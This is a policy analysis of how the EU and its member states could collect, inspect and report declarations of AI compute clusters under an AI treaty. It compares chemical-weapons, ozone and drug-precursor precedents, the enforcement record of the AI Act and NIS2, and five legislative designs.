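The OPCW's totals do not show how many of the mismatches are between EU countries, but European industry and governments have long known about the problem. In early 2016, Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, discussed it with the OPCW, the French national authority and the Commission. Chimica Oggi-Chemistry Today's *Cefic steps up cooperation against chemicals weapons discrepancies* (2016) called it "a persistent problem" that dated back to the Convention's entry into force. The similar figures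 for 2019 and 2023 suggest that meetings and guidance have not solved it.

Most of these mismatches are probably harmless, but a diverted shipment would look like one more clerical error among more than 500.

Chips should be easier to match than chemicals, because they come in whole numbers, usually have serial numbers and don't come in mixtures. But differences in timing and national thresholds would remain. Suppose a company's 40 servers leave Antwerp on 30 March and arrive in Warsaw on 2 April. If Belgium and Poland both update their registers on 31 March, the servers would be in neither register until the next update at the end of June. The treaty body would at least know from the advance notice in the MIRI draft that they had left. The gap would close if the sender's country kept the chips on its register until the recipient's country confirmed their arrival.

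### What the EU adds

The EU regulates these chemicals mainly when they leave its territory. The dual-use Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which rests on the EU's trade powers, requires a licence to export listed goods, including many of the Convention's chemicals. The list is the same throughout the EU. *Nemo Censetur Ignorare Legem* (Bianchi, Campalani and colleagues, 2025), a legal guide for chemists, notes that penalties and licensing times vary between member states. National authorities issue the licences, except in Belgium, where the three regions do, so a company in Leuven would apply to the Flemish government.

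Most listed goods move freely within the EU, but ricin and saxitoxin, two poisons in Schedule 1, need a licence even between member states. For the other goods, the seller must state on the commercial documents that the EU controls their export. The buyer therefore learns of the controls, but the Dutch authority does not learn from these documents that thiodiglycol has arrived in Rotterdam.

The same method could work for chips, and the EU's list already includes some powerful computers. A cluster law could require sellers to put the serial numbers of AI servers on the invoice and to state there that the buyer may have to declare them. Buyers could then hardly claim that they didn't know about the duty, and authorities could check invoices against the register.

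For other hazardous chemicals, the EU plays a larger role. It is a party to the Rotterdam Convention, which requires countries to warn each other about exports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. Under a 2012 EU regulation, an exporter notifies its national authority, which checks the form, and the Commission then informs the importing country through the EU's chemicals agency. A treaty on chemicals can therefore be implemented partly through EU institutions, but the Chemical Weapons Convention admits only states and deals with weapons, which made the national model the natural choice.

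At the OPCW, the EU acts mostly through foreign policy and funding. Its member states together pay about 25% of the regular budget, and the EU is the largest voluntary donor, according to the Council of the EU's *Elimination of chemical weapons*. In December 2023 the OPCW announced an EU contribution of €5.35 million. The EU also sanctions people and organisations involved with chemical weapons, with 31 people and six entities listed in July 2026.

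The member states agree on common positions before major conferences. For the 2013 review of the Convention, *Council Decision 2012/712/CFSP* (2012) committed the EU to press for timely declarations, better national laws and stronger controls on imports and exports. The decision set out a diplomatic position towards all the parties and did not require any company in Europe to report anything.

*The Chemical Weapons Convention After its Fifth Review Conference* (Ghionis and Kelle, 2024) argues that the EU could do more for the Convention through diplomatic pressure, funding, partnerships and support for reform. None of these would let EU officials inspect a plant or correct a national declaration. The Commission would also struggle to take Germany to court over a late declaration, because the EU is not a party to the Convention and has no law of its own requiring these declarations. In the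 French power station case, by contrast, the EU had joined the protocol.

### The national model applied to clusters

If the EU had not legislated, the 27 governments could set up a similar system of national authorities for compute clusters without first settling whether Article 114 covers a register or whether the AI treaty is a matter of foreign policy.

The national model also covers the armed forces. Countries may keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals to develop protection against them, and some do so in defence laboratories, such as the one in Munster, Germany. The OPCW counted 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024, and inspected 11 that year. It also inspected old chemical weapons in Belgium, France, Germany and Italy. One Dutch authority could likewise keep both the civilian and the military lists of clusters. When the company in Rotterdam sold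 400 H100s to the defence ministry, that authority could check that the chips moved from one list to the other.

Governments have declared military sites to the OPCW despite the need for secrecy. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked for its name to remain confidential, and the OPCW's public reports still call it only "a State Party". An AI treaty body would need confidentiality rules at least as strict as the OPCW's before France told it about the defence ministry's supercomputer near Paris.

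The drawback is that the quality of the European register would depend on 27 authorities, with no common inspector to compare their work. This is tolerable for chemicals because a plant that makes 200 tonnes a year needs permits, produces waste and employs people, so the national authority can find it even if the owner files no declaration. But an authority that did not look for small computing clusters would have an incomplete register without knowing it.

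Chemical plants also stay on one side of a border, so the authorities that apply the Convention have never had to decide whether a tank in Aachen and a tank in Maastricht form one plant. If a computing cluster spanned that border, the German and Dutch authorities would each need a legal right to learn from the other how the operator had connected its machines. The 27 governments could agree on one form, one way of counting and a shared list of serial numbers, but each would still have to write the agreement into national law to make companies comply.

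## How uneven enforcement would arise and what it would cost

A European register of clusters could have gaps if member states had different rules, applied the same rule with very unequal staff and budgets, or enforced it leniently against companies whose investment they wanted. The single market would make each of these problems more harmful, because a company can put its chips in a member state with a weak authority and sell computing time in the other 26.

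Few honest operators would move to another member state because its enforcement is weaker. Electricity prices, grid connections and building permits matter far more to them than reporting requirements. But an operator planning a forbidden training run would look for the authority least likely to notice it. The treaty's effectiveness therefore depends more on the weakest of the 27 authorities than on the average one.

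### Directives arrive late

Rules are most likely to differ if the EU chooses a directive. Some national parliaments finish their laws long after others. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, into national law. Six weeks later the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them (European Commission, *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*, 2024). In July 2026 it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, when they were more than 20 months late (The Record, *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*).

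Those four countries have about a third of the EU's large data centres. NIS2 also requires cloud and data centre companies to register with a national authority, which passes their details to the EU's cybersecurity agency. An authority searching for undeclared clusters would sensibly start with this list, although it covers companies rather than chips. A country that hasn't passed a law implementing NIS2 has no firm basis for making companies register.

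Parliaments might pass a short law on clusters faster than they transposed NIS2, which covers 18 sectors. The Commission's warning letters of September 2026 give some support for this. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* reports that all 27 member states were late with new rules on pollution from industry and livestock, and 26 with rules on hydrogen and gas markets. Only three were late with a rule on cobalt in toys, and eight with one that added three substances to the EU's definition of a drug. But even three late countries would leave the European register incomplete, and an operator could put a cluster in any of them.

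### A regulation still needs 27 authorities

Even under a regulation, each government has to decide who will enforce it. The AI Act required member states to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* A month after the deadline, the Commission's official list had entries for seven of the 27 countries (ECO News, *Portugal is not alone*, 2025). By March 2026 it had entries for eight, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

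The Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) gave a more recent count, relaying a report by Politico on 9 November. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had still not chosen an authority. Ten other governments had made only provisional decisions, which leaves eleven with a final one. (The Commission's list shows each country's single point of contact, so its totals are not exactly comparable.) If a cluster law had relied on the same authorities, the university in Leuven would have had no authority to receive its declaration.

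The authorities that do exist have very different backgrounds. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection office and Lithuania's telecoms regulator as their countries' contact points. Any of them could process a reporting form, but fewer would have engineers who could tell from a wiring plan whether two rooms of servers form one cluster.

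The AI Act's record probably makes the problem look worse than it would be for clusters. Governments had less reason to hurry in choosing authorities because the EU was negotiating a delay to many of the rules those authorities would enforce. An AI Act authority also has a much wider job than keeping a register. And the missing authorities did not delay the rules for general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office enforces itself.

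### Who reports under the energy rules

The closest test so far of a cluster declaration is the energy report that EU law requires from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Some of the same companies must file it, and one EU regulation sets its contents and deadlines. The first reports were due in September 2024. By 20 June 2025, about 35% of the data centres had reported (770 of an estimated 2,199), according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants wrote. Outside Germany, the share was only 25%.

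The study gives these figures for the ten member states with the most data centres:

| Member state | Estimated data centres | Data centres that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
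| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |

The study had no usable figures at all from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

Operators in Portugal and Germany had the same duty under EU law, so most of the difference must come from how countries applied it. Germany had its own energy efficiency act, with fines, from November 2023. *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025) reports that at the end of January 2025, 21 countries had not enacted the national rules needed for reporting. Three had not named a representative, so operators there could not file a report even if they wanted to.

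An EU reporting duty can bind operators directly before supporting national law is in place, as in Ireland. According to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, operators must already report under the EU regulation, although Ireland is still transposing the directive behind it. The directive leaves penalties to national law. A cluster regulation should therefore set at least a minimum fine itself, so that operators face one from the first day.

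The percentages are rough because the consultants estimated the number of data centres partly from a database that operators join voluntarily. Germany's figures also include some smaller sites, because German law requires sites of 300 kilowatts or more to report, which inflates its share. But no plausible correction would bring Sweden's share close to Germany's.

Some of the reports that did arrive contain doubtful figures. The average data centre reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, thirteen times the median, but the average energy use of that equipment was only about three times the median. The most likely explanation is that some operators entered their capacity in the wrong unit. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reports. Operators would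 worry more if a register listed their chips and the list were sent abroad.

An AI treaty would put governments under more pressure than the energy rules do, because foreign governments would be waiting for the compute reports, as they are not for electricity figures. Response rates for clusters could therefore be much higher. But a cluster law would also have to reach laboratories with only three servers, which the energy rules don't cover.

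### When a government wants the investment

It is hard to prove that a government is unwilling to act, because an authority that spares a company rarely admits it. The best-known accusation is that Ireland has been unwilling to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the company's cross-border cases. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have that office in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads their cases for the whole EU.

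In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to the Irish authority remained unresolved. The authority disputed the figures. Two of its decisions are firmer evidence of weak enforcement, because regulators from other countries overruled its drafts. For WhatsApp, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board made it reassess the amount, and the authority raised it to €225 million. In 2023 the Irish authority planned no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. The board required one, and the authority fined Meta €1.2 billion.

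Favouritism is only one possible explanation. Ireland had to investigate some of the world's richest companies on behalf of the other member states, with the resources of a country of about five million people, and every decision had to hold up on appeal. It has also imposed about €4 billion in fines, more than any other member state.

Cluster declarations would cause fewer disputes of this kind. Each cluster would fall under the authority where its building is located, so a company could not bring its Frankfurt cluster under Irish supervision by opening an office in Dublin. Whether an operator has declared its chips is also a simpler question than those in data protection cases, which involve long arguments about what the law means. But the other regulators could correct the Irish data protection decisions only because they had a draft to read, and there would be no draft to object to if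 an authority never asked a company for its declaration.

Governments will have strong reasons to please data centre companies. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* cites projections that EU data centre capacity will grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 gigawatts by 2030. The EU also plans to support seven very large AI computing centres under a €30 billion investment programme. In late October 2026 it postponed the bid deadline a second time, partly to let governments complete their funding commitments, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos. A government that invests in one of these centres will also supervise its declarations.

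One ministry can hold both roles. Ireland's contact point on the Commission's list is the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, whose department also oversees the state agency that attracts foreign investors. This overlap is a good reason to give the register to a body with no investment targets, though it does not mean that Ireland would ignore a missing declaration.

### How fast the Commission can act against a member state

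The usual remedy is an infringement procedure. Under Article 258 TFEU, the Commission sends the government a letter of formal notice and then, if the reply does not satisfy it, a "reasoned opinion" that sets a deadline for compliance. Governments normally get two months to respond at each stage. After that the Commission can take the case to the Court of Justice, but it does not have to, and it has no deadline for deciding.

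For NIS2, the Commission sent the letters on 28 November 2024 and the reasoned opinions on 7 May 2025 (CADE's *European Commission takes four countries to EU court over NIS2 delays*). It referred the cases to the Court fourteen months later, on 8 July 2026 (Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026)). A judgment will probably take another year or more.

Spain missed a deadline of 6 May 2018 to transpose a directive on how police and courts handle personal data (C-658/19). The Commission sued in September 2019, and in February 2021 the Court ordered Spain to pay €15 million plus €89,000 for each further day of delay. Spain adopted its law about three months later. The fine may well have worked, but if Spain had owed a treaty body a register every 90 days, it would have missed eleven updates before the judgment.

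The Court could fine Spain in its first judgment because Article 260(3) allows this when a member state has not notified the measures that transpose a directive. For other breaches, the Commission must first obtain a judgment that the state has broken EU law, and then return to the Court under Article 260(2) to ask for a fine if the state does not comply. This slower procedure would apply to a state that failed to name an authority under a cluster regulation. For the same reason, the Commission could not yet ask for fines in May 2025, when it took five member states to court over the national regulators that the Digital Services Act, also a regulation, had required them to appoint and empower by February 2024.

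The two-judgment route can be extremely slow when the complaint is about poor enforcement. In 1991 the Court found that France had not properly inspected its fishing ports or punished the sale of undersized fish (C-64/88). Commission inspectors kept finding such fish on sale, but the Court did not impose a fine until 2005 (C-304/02). Few cases take that long, but proving that inspectors are too lenient requires much more evidence than proving that a law is missing.

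An interim order is the quickest option. When Poland was felling trees in the protected Białowieża Forest, the Commission applied for an order on 20 July 2017 and received a provisional one a week later. To get one over a missing declaration, the Commission would have to show a similar risk of serious and irreparable harm. That should be possible if it suspects a forbidden training run at a known site, but much harder if it only knows that an authority is not looking for clusters.

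Training runs can be much shorter than any of these court cases. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about twelve days. An undeclared cluster of that size could finish seven such runs between two updates of the register, and more than fifty in the time it took the Commission to bring the NIS2 cases to court.

The Commission has so far been cautious with governments that are late in meeting their obligations under the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to open formal proceedings against them, Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports.

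### Whether Brussels would enforce the duty better

Operators could instead report to the Commission, which could then pursue a company that failed to report without first suing its government. This would remove most differences between countries, and a company would gain nothing by moving its chips from Germany to Slovakia. But the Commission can also be slow. It opened its first formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, into the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. A missing declaration is a simpler matter, but a company could still contest whether its chips formed one cluster.

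The AI Office is also small for its existing job. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, published in December 2024, Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, counted about 85 staff, only 30 or so of them working on the Act, and asked for more than 200. By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

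Just before the office gained its full powers in August, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people, which is a real improvement. However, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

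None of these plans includes visits to server rooms. If 40 inspectors worked in pairs and visited each of the EU's roughly 2,200 large data centres once every three years, each pair would have to inspect one about every ten days, not counting university clusters. The Commission would therefore need either many more inspectors or help from national authorities.

The office does not yet check compute figures very thoroughly either. In November 2026, several civil society groups and researchers pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's strictest duties depend on what AI companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

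Political pressure affects Brussels as well. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where the largest cloud companies are based. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine on Google because of talks over American tariffs. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act and that limited staff and money had hampered its enforcement.

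Governments also resist giving the Commission more power. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback by member states?* that Italy, Germany and others asked in January 2026 to limit the AI Office's new role under the AI omnibus. Some of them would presumably object to an EU inspectorate for chips too.

If the EU's AI Office enforced reporting poorly, the effects would be more even across countries but also larger. An overworked AI Office could delay the whole European register, while an overworked national office would affect only one of 27 national registers. Operators would still have less reason to shop for a lenient country under central enforcement, because they would face the same office wherever they located.

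### What the other parties would conclude

A missing national register could put the member state, the EU or both in breach of the AI treaty, depending on who had joined and on what terms. It could also damage trust in member states that were not in breach. Suppose sales records showed that European buyers had received 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the 27 registers together listed 470,000. Some of the missing 30,000 would be in clusters too small to declare. The rest could be anywhere in the EU, because chips cross its internal borders without customs checks. Finland could not prove from these totals that it had declared every chip on its territory, even if it had.

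Other parties have tolerated mismatched figures in the chemical trade for years, but they would have more reason to worry about mismatched chip figures. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about nine hours. The treaty body would have to ask for more inspections across Europe, including in countries with accurate registers.

Something similar happened with public finances. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of national income, not the 3.7% its predecessor had forecast. Greece had submitted unreliable figures before. In 2010 the EU gave Eurostat, its statistical office, wider powers to examine governments' accounts. Member states had been unwilling to grant these powers in 2005. They applied to every member state, including those whose figures nobody doubted.

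Other parties could also respond by restricting the supply of chips. In January 2025 the United States announced export rules that treated member states differently, giving ten of them almost free access to advanced AI chips and setting limits for the other 17. The Commission protested, and Washington dropped the rules in May before companies had to comply. The United States had introduced the rules because of the risk that chips would reach China, not because countries had failed to declare them.

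Under an AI treaty, if a supplier country had doubts about one member state and stopped sales only to that state, buyers there could order the same servers from a dealer in Rotterdam. The supplier could instead cut off the whole EU or demand that the other 26 member states control what they send to that state. Those controls would bring back checks on trade inside the single market, and companies in every member state would face them because one authority lacked a register.

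## Five ways to divide the work, tested on one operator

An operator with 24 H100-equivalents, half in Germany and half in Belgium, might have to declare them once, twice or not at all, depending on how Europe implemented an AI treaty. The EU could add the duty to the AI Act, pass a separate regulation with a central register, or pass a directive. The member states could also write 27 separate laws, or divide the declarations between themselves and the EU. A separate regulation looks like the most reliable way to count this operator's chips, and the EU already runs similar systems for two groups of chemicals. Under all five designs, the member states would have to declare their own military clusters.

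### One cluster, three possible totals

Suppose a company owns 12 H100s in Aachen and 12 in Liège, about 40 kilometres away. Each site has a capacity of 11,880 TFLOP/s, below the threshold of 15,840. But a connection of 100 gigabits per second joins the sites, and under *Article II* of the *Tentative Draft*, any connection above 25 gigabits per second makes them one cluster. The company therefore has a covered cluster of 24 H100-equivalents, or 23,760 TFLOP/s.

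If the German and Belgian authorities count only the chips on their own territory, each will find 12 and ask for nothing, so the cluster will appear in neither country's register.

Overlooking 24 chips would do little harm, because they would take about 16 months to complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. But an operator could exploit the same gap on a larger scale by placing exactly 16 H100s in each of the 27 member states. It would not exceed the threshold in any of them. It would have 432 chips in total, enough for a forbidden run in about 27 days, although the long distances between sites would slow it down.

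The opposite mistake occurs if each country counts the whole of any cluster that is partly on its territory. Germany and Belgium then declare 24 H100-equivalents each, and the treaty body adds them up to 48, or 47,520 TFLOP/s. Its inspectors could waste time looking for 24 chips that do not exist.

In a central register, the company would make one entry with 24 chips and two addresses. If only states could join the treaty, the Commission could still divide the entry when it passed the data on. It would record 12 chips in Germany's register and 12 in Belgium's, under the same cluster number. Two national authorities could agree to do this themselves, but there are 351 pairs of member states, so all 27 would need to use the same system.

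To test the designs on military equipment as well, suppose the Belgian defence ministry owns and runs a separate cluster of 64 H100-equivalents. The treaty body should then receive two entries totalling 88 H100-equivalents.

### Adding the duty to the AI Act

Parliament and the Council could add a chapter on hardware owners to the AI Act. Operators would declare their clusters to the AI Office. The Office would keep the register, fine operators that failed to report, and send the data to the treaty body. The company would file one form for all 24 chips, because the same rule would apply in Aachen and Liège.

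Inspections would be harder to organise. The AI Office has too few staff to visit server rooms all over Europe, and some governments have still not chosen the national authorities that could help.

The firearms case, in which the Court of Justice let the EU add security rules to an existing internal market law, gives this design some legal support. But if the company used its 24 chips only to develop models that it had not yet released, it could argue that the Act's exemption for research and development applied to it. The new chapter would have to state that this exemption does not cover cluster declarations.

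The Act's military exclusion would keep the Belgian ministry's cluster out of the AI Office's register. The office would report 24 H100-equivalents, and Belgium would have to report the other 64 itself.

The AI Act took 38 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to adoption in June 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models began to apply 14 months later. Amending it can be much faster. The AI omnibus entered into force eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But the omnibus mainly simplified and postponed rules, and legislators had to finish before some of those rules were due to take effect in August 2026. A chapter that imposed duties on a new group of companies and universities would probably take longer.

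### A separate regulation with a central register

Under a separate regulation, operators would report to a register run by the Commission, and national authorities would carry out inspections and impose fines. The EU already divides the work this way for chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Both the EU and its member states are parties to the protocol.

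*Regulation (EU) 2024/590* (2024) requires companies that make or trade in ozone-depleting substances, such as the halons in some fire extinguishers, to report to the Commission by 31 March each year. National authorities can see the reports of companies in their own country. A companion law covers fluorinated gases, including the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Companies report these gases through the Commission's F-gas Portal, and those that put large amounts of HFCs on the market must have an independent auditor confirm the figures.

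Registration in the portal also serves as an import and export licence. Customs officers check that an importer is registered before releasing the gas. The same method could reveal owners of undeclared clusters. If customs officers in Rotterdam released AI servers only to registered importers, the Commission would know which companies to ask about the chips.

National authorities enforce both laws and normally visit companies without warning. Each member state sets its own penalties, but the EU requires the maximum fine for illegal production, trade or use to be at least five times the market value of the goods, and at least eight times for a repeat offence within five years. If a cluster law copied the five-times rule, the maximum fine for hiding 24 H100s, worth about $750,000 in 2025, would be at least $3.75 million in every member state.

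The European Union also treats companies with the same beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns them) as one company when it allocates HFC quotas. A cluster law would need a similar rule. Otherwise, the operator could put the Aachen chips in a German subsidiary and the Liège chips in a Belgian one, and each would claim to own only 12 chips.

These laws also avoid the mismatched trade figures that are common under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the ozone regulation, "import" means entry into the EU's customs territory. A shipment from Leverkusen to Rotterdam is therefore not an import, and nobody has to match a German figure with a Dutch one. A treaty body could receive figures on chip transfers in the same form if it agreed to treat the EU as one territory.

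The precedents have two weaknesses. Central reporting misses people who stay outside the system, and HFC smuggling became a serious problem after the EU cut its quotas sharply in 2018. Both laws also rest on the EU's environmental powers, so the EU did not have to show that they would improve the internal market. It would have to show this for a cluster law under Article 114.

### Drug precursors, a system becoming more central

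The drug precursor rules, which implement a 1988 UN convention, are a closer legal model because they rest on Article 114's predecessor. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* (2004), however, companies still report to national authorities rather than directly to the Commission. These authorities also issue licences, inspect premises and apply national penalties. They enter information in a European database, which the Commission uses to prepare its summary for the International Narcotics Control Board.

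In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a more centralised system. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would merge the separate rules on internal and external trade and create one electronic system for licences, registrations and customer checks. The electronic system would compile reports automatically from data that companies and authorities had already entered, so periodic reports would be unnecessary. National authorities would still decide on licences and carry out inspections. The Commission's impact assessment identifies uneven enforcement between member states as one cause of the current problems.

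The proposal combines Article 114 with the EU's powers over trade and customs cooperation. The same combination could support a cluster law covering both declarations and chip exports. The proposal also forbids member states from obstructing compliant companies' sales of precursors, a guarantee that the tobacco advertising directive lacked.

The two systems would also be fairly similar in size. In 2023 there were about 4,000 active licences or registrations for drug precursors. The EU has roughly 2,200 large data centres and an unknown number of smaller clusters. The Commission estimates that the internal market part of the drug precursor system will need about €1.3 million from 2028, including staff, and that the external trade part could need up to €24 million. The compute register could cost more because cluster data would need stronger protection than most chemical records.

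*Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing for the European Parliament, described the proposal as still in progress in June (Bąkowski 2026), so it is not a finished precedent.

### What a separate regulation could require from a ministry

EU chemical laws treat armed forces in different ways. HFCs supplied for military equipment are exempt from the quotas, but companies that supply or receive them must still register and report. The current drug precursor rules let national authorities give armed forces special licences. The European Commission now wants to exclude armed forces from the precursor rules when they act within their official duties.

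For halons, governments themselves must tell the Commission each year how much is installed, used or stored for "critical uses", which include fire protection in military vehicles and submarines. EU law therefore already requires governments to include some military equipment in a national total, although they do not have to say where it is.

A cluster regulation could similarly require Belgium to state the total capacity of its military clusters. Belgium might report "64 H100-equivalents" without giving an address, or refuse under Article 346 TFEU if it could justify the secrecy. But the treaty drafts also require the location, and Belgium itself would have to send that to the treaty body. The Commission's register would contain the company's 24 chips and, at most, a total for the ministry.

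Because of the ERTA rule, member states would probably need the EU's authorisation to join a states-only treaty once the regulation existed.

The laws on ozone and fluorinated gases took 22 months from the Commission's proposals in April 2022 to signature. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, Parliament endorsed the agreed text on fluorinated gases in January 2024, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 7 February. The first full annual reports under the new rules were due in March 2025, almost three years after the proposals. The Commission already had reporting systems from earlier laws, but it would have to build a cluster register from scratch.

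### A directive and 27 versions of it

Under a directive, each of the 27 member states would pass its own law for operators to follow, and national authorities would collect declarations and inspect clusters. The authorities could then send the data to the treaty body directly or through the Commission.

The directive would have to specify which country handles a cluster that crosses a border. Choosing the country with more chips would not work for the company in Aachen and Liège, because each site has 12. The directive would need a second rule for ties, such as choosing the country where the operator has its main office. If the main office were in Aachen, the German authority would register all 24 chips and ask the Belgian authority to inspect the 12 in Liège.

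Even a well-drafted directive would fail at first if Belgium were late in putting it into national law, because until then no authority could enforce it against a private company. In Case 80/86 (1987), which concerned the Dutch prosecution of a café owner who had stocked carbonated tap water as "mineral water", the Court held that a directive could not by itself create or increase criminal liability. A Belgian official could not rely on the directive alone to fine the company for failing to declare its Liège chips. Germany could require the company to report them if its main office were in Aachen, but could not send inspectors to Liège.

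Like a regulation, the directive could not cover the Belgian ministry's cluster. But the Belgian parliament would have to pass a law anyway to implement the directive, and it could include the ministry in that law. One authority would then hold both lists, although a different office could handle the secret part.

A directive that set only minimum rules would probably leave member states free to join the treaty. But it would need the same justification under Article 114 as a regulation, and it would take longer to put in place. The Commission proposed NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, in December 2020. The deadline for national laws came 46 months later, and many countries missed it.

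### Twenty-seven laws under a states-only treaty

If the EU had not legislated, national parliaments and authorities could do all the work, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Belgium could list its ministry in the same register as private operators.

The military cluster would therefore cause no legal difficulty, but the civilian one might. If Germany and Belgium each counted only the chips on their own territory, the treaty body would see only the ministry's 64 H100-equivalents. If both declared the whole cross-border cluster, it would be counted twice, and the total would be 112 H100-equivalents instead of 88. Using the same cluster number in both declarations would prevent both errors.

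No Article 114 dispute would arise, since the EU would not be passing a law. But the member states would still need the EU's permission for the treaty's rules on chip exports. Existing EU rules could also delay national laws. A 2015 directive requires governments to notify the Commission of certain technical rules for products and online services, and normally to wait three months before adopting them. The directive exempts some laws that implement international agreements and allows a faster procedure for emergencies. A cluster law might qualify for one of these, but a government would need to check first.

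Some countries can take years longer than others to legislate. Germany passed its chemical weapons act about a year after the Convention's signing, and Ireland about four years after. A determined government could legislate within the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for the first register, but Europe's register would be complete only when the slowest government had finished.

### Dividing the declarations between the Union and the states

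The EU and its member states could each declare the clusters they are best able to count. Parliament and the Council would regulate civilian clusters and require their operators to report to the Commission. Each government would list the clusters its armed forces and intelligence services run. National authorities would inspect civilian sites, and each government would arrange any access to military ones.

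In the example, the EU would declare the company's 24 H100-equivalents and Belgium would declare the ministry's 64, for the correct total of 88. Adding the duty to the AI Act or passing a separate regulation would lead to much the same arrangement if the treaty covered military clusters, because Belgium would have to declare those itself. But with a planned division, the treaty body would know from the start whom to ask.

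The Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards and the Montreal Protocol show that such a division can work. Under the Montreal Protocol, the Commission reports the EU's imports and exports of HFCs and ozone-depleting substances, while the member states are responsible for reporting how much they produce and destroy. The Commission still prepares draft figures for them and gives them time to check for inconsistencies. It could help with cluster registers in the same way, for example by comparing companies' sales to defence ministries with the totals governments declared.

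Changes of ownership would need careful reporting. Suppose the company sold its 12 chips in Liège to the Belgian ministry, which moved them into its own cluster. The 12 left in Aachen would fall below the threshold, so the EU's declaration would go from 24 to zero, while Belgium's would rise from 64 to 76. The declared total would fall by 12 although no chip had disappeared. The treaty body would need a notice explaining both changes, or it might suspect that someone had hidden the Aachen chips.

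This design best fits the limits of the EU's powers, but it requires the most coordination. The treaty would have to admit the EU as a party or allow a second agreement that the EU could join. The Additional Protocol took more than five and a half years to enter into force. If the civilian and military parts of an AI agreement could start separately, the military lists might be ready much sooner, because a ministry can count its own machines without a new law.

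### Whether any design could meet the 120-day deadline

The EU has taken a law from proposal to application within 120 days in an emergency, though none of the laws used for comparison here moved that fast. The Commission proposed the regulation on COVID-19 certificates on 17 March 2021, and it applied from 1 July, 106 days later. National authorities issued the certificates, and the Commission set up the system that let each country check the others'.

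Governments were eager to reopen travel before the summer but might be less eager to inspect data centres. The data they would have to agree on would also be more sensitive. Still, the certificate shows that the EU can pass a short law and connect 27 national systems within the time the MIRI draft allows. For a cluster register, the Commission would be wise to prepare the text and test the electronic forms during the treaty negotiations.

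The times in the table come from comparable laws and agreements and are not forecasts for a cluster law. "Commission" includes the AI Office where the duty is part of the AI Act.

| | AI Act amendment | Separate regulation | Directive | 27 national laws | Divided declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who legislates | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council, then 27 parliaments | 27 parliaments | Parliament and Council for civilian clusters; states for military ones |
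| Who collects declarations | AI Office | Commission | National authorities | National authorities | Commission for civilian clusters; states for military ones |
| Who inspects | AI Office, with national help | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities; governments arrange military access |
| Who reports to the treaty body | Commission, on the states' behalf if only states can join | Commission, on the states' behalf if only states can join | Each state, or the Commission for them | Each state | Commission and each state |
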